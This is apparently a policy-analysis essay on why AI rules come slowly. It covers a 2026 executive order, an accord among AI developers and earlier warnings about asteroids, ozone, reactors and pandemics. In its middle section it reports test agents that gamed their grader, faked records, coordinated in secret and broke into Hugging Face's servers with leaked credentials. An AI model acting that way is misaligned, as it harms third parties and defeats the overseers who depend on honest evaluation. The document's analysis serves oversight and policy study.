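There is also direct evidence of opposition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Aguirre accused large technology companies of "aggressively lobbying against regulation" as early as March 2024. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Aguirre and Pritzker are both parties to the dispute, so their statements are weaker evidence than the fund and the veto.

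But opposition from companies doesn't always stop a measure. The chip controls went ahead even though Nvidia had warned investors in August 2022 that an earlier round of license requirements put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk. Illinois passed its audit requirement with broad support, a year after California left compulsory audits out.

Some of the delay also comes from people who want regulation but disagree about its design. The Senate talks stalled partly over who should test the models. When House members published their draft in June, Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI. Vance's worry about China could also lead an official to reject a pause without any lobbying.

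The levers of 2023 were also less complete than the criticism implies. The institute wanted audits for models trained on "large amounts of compute" but didn't say how much, and it left each government to decide which body would act. Companies can exploit such gaps when they lobby, because it is easy to predict terrible consequences from a rule that has not been drafted. With a precise draft, opponents at least have to say which duty they object to and what it would cost them.

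How much politics explains the lack of action depends on the scenario. For the misuse scenario, governments have had workable proposals for years, and the main obstacle now seems to be getting them adopted. For the loss-of-control scenario, detailed limits on automated research reached Congress only in 2026, so both the analysis and the political response came late. For the gradual scenario, the analysis is still missing, so opposition from companies can hardly explain the lack of a plan. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told The Atlantic that no country seems to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

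## Timing a proposal: incidents and demonstrations in 2026

A proposal can stall for years while companies oppose it and lawmakers disagree about its design, but governments sometimes act within weeks of an accident. One could conclude that policy changes because of events rather than analyses.

Political scientists have a more careful version of this idea. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments change course when officials take a problem seriously, somebody has already worked out a proposal, and the political climate favors action. He called such a moment a *policy window* and warned that it usually closes quickly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines *focusing events*, which can open such a window. These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and officials and the public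 learn about them at almost the same time. If Kingdon and Birkland are right, an event attracts attention, but the measure that follows depends on which proposals are ready and who opposes them. Washington's response to two events in 2026 provides a rough test of this.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 demonstrated the model's hacking skill. The model hadn't attacked anyone, so this wasn't an accident, but it still fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it revealed the possibility of greater future harm.

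Within a month, officials were discussing a strict response. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House might give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. A day later, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett went further, saying on television that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

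President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, with technology executives present, but called it off a few hours beforehand. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his adviser David Sacks since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation." But OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, whose sources said the opponents succeeded because they could appeal to like-minded officials, including some on the vice president's staff.

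Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) stresses how much narrower it was, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical." The main known difference is that the draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with partners, and the signed order reduced this to 30. According to The Washington Times (2026), the draft was already voluntary and contained most of the order's other parts. The larger retreat seems to have come earlier, because the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

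### What the order covers

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary early-access framework. The NSA's director uses the test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Under the framework, developers can give the government early access to such models and choose, together with officials, which trusted partners get them next.

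The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It requires CISA to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools. In the misuse scenario, these measures address both promising control points: access to the model and the utilities' weak networks.

The shorter review may not give defenders enough time to fix the flaws they find. In the earlier invented example, they needed one month to find a flaw in grid software and two more to write a fix. A 90-day review would cover both steps before any other partner got the model, while a 30-day review covers only the first. Trusted partners can continue the work afterward, but the order doesn't require the developer to wait until they finish.

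The order doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons, AI systems that pursue their own goals, or dangers from models that a company uses only internally. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty, and one clause states that the section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

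Outsiders can't judge how well even the cyber part works. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that companies had agreed to the voluntary framework but that the administration didn't plan to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know the thresholds, which models they cover, or who the trusted partners are.

A directive from officials led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 only ten days after Trump signed the order. Officials could evidently stop a model without a licensing system, but they had no public test for when to do so.

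### Did Mythos cause the order?

The order does not mention Mythos, but Hassett was discussing how to vet models like it, and the order's focus on cyber abilities matches what Anthropic had demonstrated. This is fairly good evidence that the model influenced the order's timing and subject.

The ideas were older than Mythos. Leading developers already let CAISI test their models voluntarily. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, see the framework as a continuation of the Biden administration's 2023 agreements with developers, which covered security tests before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had gone further in September 2025, proposing a bill that would make reviews by the Energy Department compulsory. An anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said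 the White House was already developing a framework for security testing before Mythos came out.

Kingdon's account fits these events well. Officials already had proposals, Mythos made the problem urgent, and the political climate favored the mildest version. Hawley supported the order but said he would still prefer mandatory reviews.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second event, in July, was an actual attack. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The best public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

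OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and capture a secret code. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many of the agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

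| Date | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| July 8 | One agent started a message board in a shared store of software packages, and more than 50 others joined within hours |
| July 9 | They worked out how to forge the secret codes, but believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it |
| July 10 | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them |
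| July 11 | Agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server leak data, and by the afternoon they could run their own code on the company's servers |
| July 12 | Many agents reached the end of their runs, and the attack lost momentum |

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and recognized that the attack was out of bounds. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained actions the agents had faked. These all appeared to be small experiments aimed at the scorer rather than at people.

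This incident is much closer to the loss-of-control scenario than a chatbot's mistake would be. The agents cooperated on a goal that OpenAI hadn't given them and tried to falsify the evidence. But they were trying to get a passing grade, and the attack faded when their runs ended. The incident does not show that they would have resisted a shutdown.

The investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and could remove nonpublic information from the report. It first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, or how the company planned to fix the problem. They also left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

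The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They didn't notice the copies lying, but aren't confident they would have caught it. Their account is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of how training produced the behavior or how common it is.

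Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the cooperation sets an excellent precedent, and Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make so much detail public. That also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's goodwill, since OpenAI could have refused or offered only the first two days.

### The accord of September 29

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the attack among the most consequential shocks in AI's history and reported that OpenAI had slowed its development of frontier models. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

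On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short text committing them to four layers of controls. Trump called it "morally binding." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the accord imposes no new regulatory requirements but mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

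Reporters have linked the accord to the attack more explicitly than officials have. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack "ignited the latest safety push." Trump reportedly praised the companies' self-policing and promised to catch people who misuse AI, which is a different danger. The accord's wording is better evidence of a link, because it requires signatories to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed similar incidents by then, so the clause probably reflects these incidents together rather than one attack.

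The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The last column below is a judgment about what each layer might have done in July. Its final row draws on a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attack (summarized in Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

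| Layer | Deadline | What it might have done in July |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by December 31, minimum standards by January 31 | Alerted staff when supposedly isolated agents began exchanging messages |
| Internal team that checks the controls | December 31 | Found the message boards in use since May |
| External auditor | Hired by December 31 | Discovered the weak isolation, if OpenAI had opened its test systems to the auditor |
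| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by January 31 | Heard the warnings that executives had brushed aside |

All four layers could have helped, but companies can meet the deadlines by doing little. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 30 has kept its promise, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Of the six parts of a usable rule, the accord now has duty-holders, actions and dates, but it has no consequence for missing a deadline and no agreed way for outsiders to check compliance.

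As with the June order, the ideas predated the event. Banks and other firms have long separated the staff who run controls from those who check them. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) proposed adapting this arrangement to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute asked governments for outside audits in 2023, and Illinois made them compulsory on July 6, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The accord adopted the idea of an audit but did not make it a legal duty.

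### Whether the accord fits the scenario or only the incident

The accord's controls extend beyond the issues raised by the incident to biological and chemical risks, and they apply during training. But they don't cover the step that matters most in the loss-of-control scenario, which is handing research to AI systems. A signatory may do this without telling anyone, as long as it has the four layers in place.

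The auditors may also rely on tests that have already failed. In his Senate testimony the day after the signing, Kokotajlo said that the models in the attack had apparently received reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. An auditor who repeated those evaluations in June would probably have approved the models. Kokotajlo expects such tests to become less informative as AI systems get better at recognizing them. He also warned that a company with automated research would run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

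An auditor could learn more by trying to break the barriers around the models, as in the invented rule for automated research, and by reading records of what the models did during ordinary work. The accord allows both methods but doesn't require them.

### Fast measures and weak ones

Trump signed the order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the companies signed the accord 80 days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The chip controls came 30 months after the analysis they resembled, and Illinois required audits 39 months after the Future of Life Institute's brief. So events did produce faster responses, but these were voluntary, while the chip controls and the Illinois audit requirement were binding.

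Part of the difference comes from the legal form. A president can sign an order in a morning, while a legislature needs hearings, votes and often a second attempt. Two cases can't show how often events lead to measures. Counting only the incidents that preceded an order or an accord would leave out those that no measure followed, the same mistake as judging supply-chain studies by the chip controls.

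The two cases still suggest how to prepare. Fifty-six days is too little time to find a control point, draft a rule and test it in a story, so an author has to finish this work before the event. Opponents will also be ready, and in May a few overnight conversations were enough to stop a signing, so a proposal also needs supporters inside the administration who can answer objections the same day.

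A prepared draft can also go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. Anyone who keeps a draft ready should review its thresholds and definitions at least once a year.

Officials should be able to see how the draft relates to the incident, but it should also cover the next step of the scenario. In September, an author could have proposed the log of training runs from the invented rule and a right for outside investigators to inspect it. The Hugging Face attack showed why outsiders need such records, and the log would also show how far a company had automated its research.

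### How much evidence to wait for

A focusing event gives officials evidence they lacked before, which raises the question of whether they should have waited for it. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding rather than hype. They don't treat this as a reason to do nothing, because they also want policy to produce evidence faster. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

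In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that officials who set the standard of proof too high will neglect new or diffuse dangers, because evidence accumulates most easily for harms that have already happened and are simple to measure. Companies also control much of the information. The paper notes that tobacco firms in the 1960s and oil firms in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

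The comparison with tobacco can be unfair, since many people who ask for evidence about AI are sincere, and the evidence for a loss of control was thin in early 2025. But if OpenAI's executives ignored warnings months before the attack, the company had some relevant evidence while outsiders were still debating whether any existed.

A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it causes $10 billion of harm a year, and a rule costing $2 billion a year would prevent all of it. After one year, a study will show whether the danger is real. The table gives each choice's expected benefit minus its cost.

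| Choice | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Wait for the study, then decide | None | $2.4 billion |
| Adopt a rule now and repeal it if the study finds no danger | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |

From the second year on, waiting is better than a rule that nobody can repeal, but a temporary rule is better than either. This supports expiry dates and regular reviews. The result changes if the study can't happen without the rule, for example because a company holds the data and won't share it, since officials then learn nothing from waiting. The example also assumes that society can bear the harm for a year, which isn't true of a permanent loss of control.

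A rule would have produced better evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. A legislature could require a public body to send investigators whenever a model enters another organization's systems without permission, and let them decide for themselves what period to examine and what questions to ask. Such a duty follows from the reasoning of both papers, and it imposes little burden if no incident occurs. The June framework does much worse by either paper's standard, because the government keeps its benchmark secret and outside researchers can't learn from it.

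The demonstration of Mythos's abilities was already strong, and Trump gave China as his reason for postponing the order, so more evidence would not have settled the argument in May. Evidence about loss of control may also become harder to get. Researchers currently learn a lot by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, which is how the investigators knew why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the period in which researchers can do this seems to be ending. If he is right, an official who waits for better evidence before deciding on automated research could end up with less than investigators had in August.

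## What became of warnings about asteroids, ozone, reactors and pandemics

Long before AI, governments had to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting on warnings of catastrophe. Warnings about asteroids, the ozone layer, nuclear reactors and pandemics had very different outcomes. This section compares what the analysis found in each case, whether it identified a control point, who had power over that point, what a measure would cost, and what officials adopted and when.

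### Asteroids

In 1990 Congress asked NASA to work out how astronomers could find dangerous asteroids faster. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, published in 1992, concluded that the greatest risk came from objects more than 1 kilometer across, which could cause a global catastrophe. In a 2003 study, NASA estimated that there were about 1,100 near-Earth objects of this size and that one hits the Earth about every 500,000 years. Objects of 50 to 100 meters, roughly the smallest that get through the atmosphere, hit about once in a thousand years but destroy only a limited area.

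A simple average shows why the rarer danger got more attention. If a large impact killed a billion people, it would cause

1 billion ÷ 500,000 years = 2,000 deaths a year,

even though almost every year would have none.

The control point for asteroids was early detection. An asteroid that could hit the Earth typically makes hundreds of moderately close passes first, NASA explained, so an early search should leave plenty of time to respond. (Comets on very long orbits would give much less warning.) Some American and Russian weapons experts wanted to shoot asteroids down at a few days' notice, but nobody had or planned a system to detect them that late.

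*An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes a specific proposal, a network of six telescopes with mirrors 2 to 3 meters across. NASA expected such a network to shorten the search from several centuries to about 25 years, and to cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Congress could pay for it and NASA could run it, so no company had to change its behavior.

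Even so, nobody built the network. A second NASA group reported in 1995 that astronomers had found only about 7 percent of the large objects (NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*). At a 1998 hearing, Representative Dana Rohrabacher complained that NASA had $50 million for a satellite to send back pictures of the Earth, a project the vice president favored, but not a few million for the search (*Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*).

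That year NASA took on the goal of finding 90 percent of the large objects within ten years, and it succeeded about three years late. ECN's *NASA catalogs thousands asteroids near Earth* (2011) reports that astronomers had found 93 percent by December 2011. The goal had also become easier, because better surveys lowered the estimated total from the 2,000 objects NASA assumed in 1995 to roughly 1,000 in 2011. Reaching 90 percent therefore meant finding about 900 objects instead of 1,800.

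The search changed only what people knew about the asteroids. If none of the known objects will hit the Earth in the next century, and the undiscovered 7 percent account for 7 percent of the original risk, the estimated yearly chance of a large impact falls from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 7 million.

NASA's analysis probably determined what the search looked for, but it may not explain why the money came in 1998. Astronomers had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. For a short time in March 1998, they warned that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and two films about impacts came out within months. The US Air Force also had telescopes and detectors for tracking satellites that worked well for asteroids, which made the search much cheaper than the 1992 plan.

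NASA's progress toward a later goal supports the view that cost mattered. Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of objects over 140 meters by 2020, and the National Research Council warned that this might require one or more new observatories. By the deadline, NASA had found well under half of these objects. The space telescope it is now building for this search costs more than $1 billion.

### The ozone layer

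In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. They had a theory of how the damage would happen but no measurements showing that it had begun. At a press conference they said a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays.

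Spray cans were a good place to regulate CFCs because they accounted for about half of American CFC use and manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants. Three federal agencies already had power over these products, and in 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began petitioning agencies to use it. CFC producers objected that nobody had proved any damage. Rowland replied that the industry's belief that the chemicals were safe to release was also only a hypothesis.

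The agencies announced a ban on nonessential CFC sprays on March 17, 1978, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By then the ban required little change, because many shoppers had stopped buying the sprays and some manufacturers had already switched away from CFCs. It did not cover refrigerators or air conditioners, and it did not affect most other countries.

An international agreement took much longer. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. The following year, the American chemist Susan Solomon explained how clouds in the cold polar stratosphere speed up ozone destruction, according to OpenMind, a popular science site. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European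 Community signed the Montreal Protocol (*Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013)).

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and governments later tightened it into a complete phaseout. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues credit the Protocol with ending 99 percent of world production of the chemicals it covers (*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018).

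The ozone hole may not be the main reason for this success. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played little part in the talks because scientists hadn't yet established its cause. Another explanation is that DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to profit from selling substitutes. But its chairman was still telling senators in March 1988 that the evidence didn't justify deep cuts. The company announced that it would stop making CFCs about three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses outside Antarctica as well.

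The economics were also unusually favorable. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075 and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Unlike a company in the AI race, the United States expected to gain by acting first. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

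CFC substitutes probably matter less as an independent explanation for ozone regulation than they seem to, because the prospect of regulation helped create the substitutes that later made it cheap. Replacements for CFCs in spray cans already existed, but DuPont largely stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986 as an agreement came closer.

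### Reactors

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a reactor accident could, at worst, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactors then grew larger, and a 1965 update put the worst case at perhaps 45,000 deaths, a figure the AEC did not release for eight years. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC's leaders came to want a study that would also show how unlikely such accidents were. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

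Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident had failed badly. The table shows what each estimate implies for 1,000 reactors, a number the industry once hoped to build. The estimates use somewhat different definitions of an accident, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | Chance per reactor per year | Accidents among 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's figure for the 1965 update, as an upper limit | 1 in 500 | Two a year |
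| Draft Reactor Safety Study, 1974 | 1 in 17,000 | One every 17 years |
| Common expert judgment | 1 in 1 million | One every 1,000 years |
| Another calculation for the 1965 update | 1 in 100 million or less | One every 100,000 years or less often |

In 1972, the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to lead the new study. Nearly 60 people worked on it, combining event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) puts the cost at $3 million.

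The draft's figure of 1 in 17,000 was about 60 times higher than the experts' usual estimate of one in a million. The team also found that regulators had worried mostly about the sudden break of a large pipe, although small leaks, operators' mistakes and single faults that disable several safeguards at once contributed more to the risk. The NRC had power over all of these possible control points because it licensed every commercial reactor.

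The NRC mostly publicized the reassuring part of the study instead. In its press release for the final version in October 1975, it said that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The executive summary compared the risk from reactors with the risks from plane crashes and other dangers whose frequency was much better known.

Critics in Congress and elsewhere attacked the study so strongly that the NRC appointed seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain it understated the uncertainty. They also criticized the NRC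 for doing too little about small leaks and human error.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written from the industry's side, disputed the review's verdict on the numbers and argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. But it agreed that the stated range of uncertainty was too narrow.

On January 18, 1979, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie informed Congress that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the executive summary. In a statement enclosed with his letter (Hendrie 1979), the commission added that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, and it told staff they could use the estimates to compare designs but not as the main basis for a decision. Jackson and colleagues defend models of AI risk on similar grounds. According to Tom Murley, a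 senior official, the commission's announcement in practice discouraged NRC staff from using the method at all.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread their instruments shut off pumps they needed. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history named after the study's report number, reports that Rasmussen's team had foreseen part of the accident. They had identified small leaks as a route to a damaged core and had predicted that the containment building would hold back most of the radiation. But they had studied a different reactor design and had not found this sequence of errors.

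The accident is also weak evidence about whether the overall figure was right. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.3 percent at 1 in 17,000, and about 0.04 percent at one in a million. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the old expert judgment, but it was unlikely under either estimate.

According to NRC (1995), both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of the method, called probabilistic risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's new chairman considered it important for licensing and for setting research priorities. The study had identified a total loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988, 13 years after the study. In 1995 it adopted a general policy of using the method in all regulatory matters.

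The accident alone would probably have led to better training and control rooms, since investigators could see what the operators had done wrong. The study gave them a way to look for accidents that hadn't happened yet. The method's later expansion also had a commercial motive, because it can show which requirements do little for safety. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, from Congress's auditors, notes that competition in the electricity market would put pressure on the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on utilities. Industry support in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that the warning persuaded anyone.

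### Pandemics

In June 2001 several research institutes held an exercise called Dark Winter near Washington. Former officials, with former Senator Sam Nunn playing the president, had to respond to a smallpox attack that began in three states. They had about 12 million doses of vaccine and soon ran out. Within two simulated weeks, the disease had reached 25 states, and the organizers projected up to a million deaths if the players couldn't contain it.

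The exercise pointed to a simple control point, because vaccination can stop smallpox from spreading. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could order more vaccine if Congress paid. In November 2001, five months after the exercise, HHS signed a $428 million contract for 155 million doses, or about $2.76 a dose. With older supplies and other orders, the government soon had enough for every American.

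Dark Winter probably wasn't the main cause of the larger order. The attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that followed had made bioterrorism an urgent political issue, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. Nunn described the exercise to a House subcommittee in July 2001, so Congress had heard about its lesson before the attacks. At most, one can reasonably say that the exercise helped make expanding an existing order look sensible when the money became available.

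The US government found it easier to buy smallpox vaccine than to persuade people to take it. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers. Fewer than 40,000 volunteered, partly because the vaccine has rare but serious side effects and no attack had happened.

In 2019, HHS ran a much larger exercise, Crimson Contagion. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and many hospitals responded to an imaginary flu that began in China and spread through international tourists. According to HuffPost, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill in the scenario. The exercise exposed confusion over which agency was in charge, as well as shortages of money and of equipment that American factories couldn't quickly make.

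Many bodies shared power over these problems. Congress controlled the money and the legal authority, HHS and the emergency management agency had overlapping roles, and states and hospitals bought much of their own equipment. No single order could fix all this, and factories for masks and ventilators would have cost far more than an exercise. Few people saw the findings, too. *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (HHS, October 2019) was marked for official use only. HHS released the official version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), in September 2020 after a Freedom of Information Act request.

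By the time COVID-19 arrived, officials had acted on few of the findings. Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022), a report by the committee's Democratic majority, blames decades of neglected warnings and an early federal response that didn't match the severity of the crisis. The report is a partisan account of a Republican administration's response, though its criticism of earlier planning covers both parties.

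A less damning explanation is that there was no time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak on December 30, less than three months after the draft. Nobody could have rebuilt the supply of masks by then, although officials could have settled who was in charge. The White House later cited President Trump's September 2019 order on improving flu vaccines as a response to the exercise, but that order was of little use against a coronavirus.

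Dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department took part in the exercise, and Government Technology reported that many of them later led the state's response to COVID-19. A count of adopted measures would not capture this benefit.

Money for preparedness tends to follow an outbreak rather than a warning. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola. Some of that money went to the HHS office that later ran Crimson Contagion.

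### The cases compared

The table lists the two pandemic exercises separately because their outcomes were so different.

| Warning | Control point | Who had power over it | Cost of acting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1992 | Finding large objects decades ahead | Congress and NASA | A few million dollars a year | A search goal after 6 years, met after 19 |
| Ozone, 1974 | CFCs in spray cans, later all CFC production | Three US agencies, then governments and a few producers | Low for sprays; about $21 billion for the US under the Protocol | A US ban after 4 years, a treaty after 13 |
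| Reactors, 1975 | Small leaks, operators' errors, loss of power | The NRC | Several million dollars for the study; repairs varied by plant | Wider use after the 1979 accident, a rule on power loss after 13 years |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Vaccination | HHS, with money from Congress | $428 million for the main order | A contract after 5 months |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Several, including supplies and command | Congress, federal agencies, states and hospitals | High, and spread across many budgets | Little before COVID-19 |

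The two fastest measures, the vaccine order and the ban on CFC sprays, were both definite actions that a few federal bodies could take at a modest cost. Crimson Contagion had none of these advantages. A low cost wasn't enough by itself, since the asteroid search needed only a few million dollars a year and was still delayed for six years.

A disaster helped when someone had already worked out a measure and there was still time to use it. The anthrax letters came a year after the first large vaccine order. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the NRC already had a method but had just discouraged its staff from using it. COVID-19 came too soon after the Crimson Contagion exercise for its lessons to be used. A disaster isn't always necessary, though. US agencies banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

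Four cases are too few to establish a rule. A named lever, low cost, few actors and a well-timed disaster can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the table contains only a few of them. The features also tend to occur together, since a measure that few people have to carry out is usually cheaper. It is also easy to find a clear lever in a warning after learning that the government used it. A fairer test would be to score a random sample of old warnings before looking up what happened.

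A proposal can specify who should act, under what legal power and how, and still fail. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed ending the routine use of penicillin in animal feed because it could breed resistant bacteria. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2011, after decades of opposition from Congress and the farm industry.

AI differs from these cases in ways that mostly make prevention harder. Asteroids don't react to defenses, but an attacker who loses access to one AI model will look for another, and an AI system may learn to recognize safety tests. A terrorist could also have responded to the smallpox stockpile by choosing a different disease. NASA could spend 13 years on its search because the asteroids stayed much the same, whereas the hardest step in a cyberattack may change within a year or two. Probably the largest difference is that frontier developers earn their money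 from the same abilities that create the danger, and they have no safer product that would do the same work. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell replacements.
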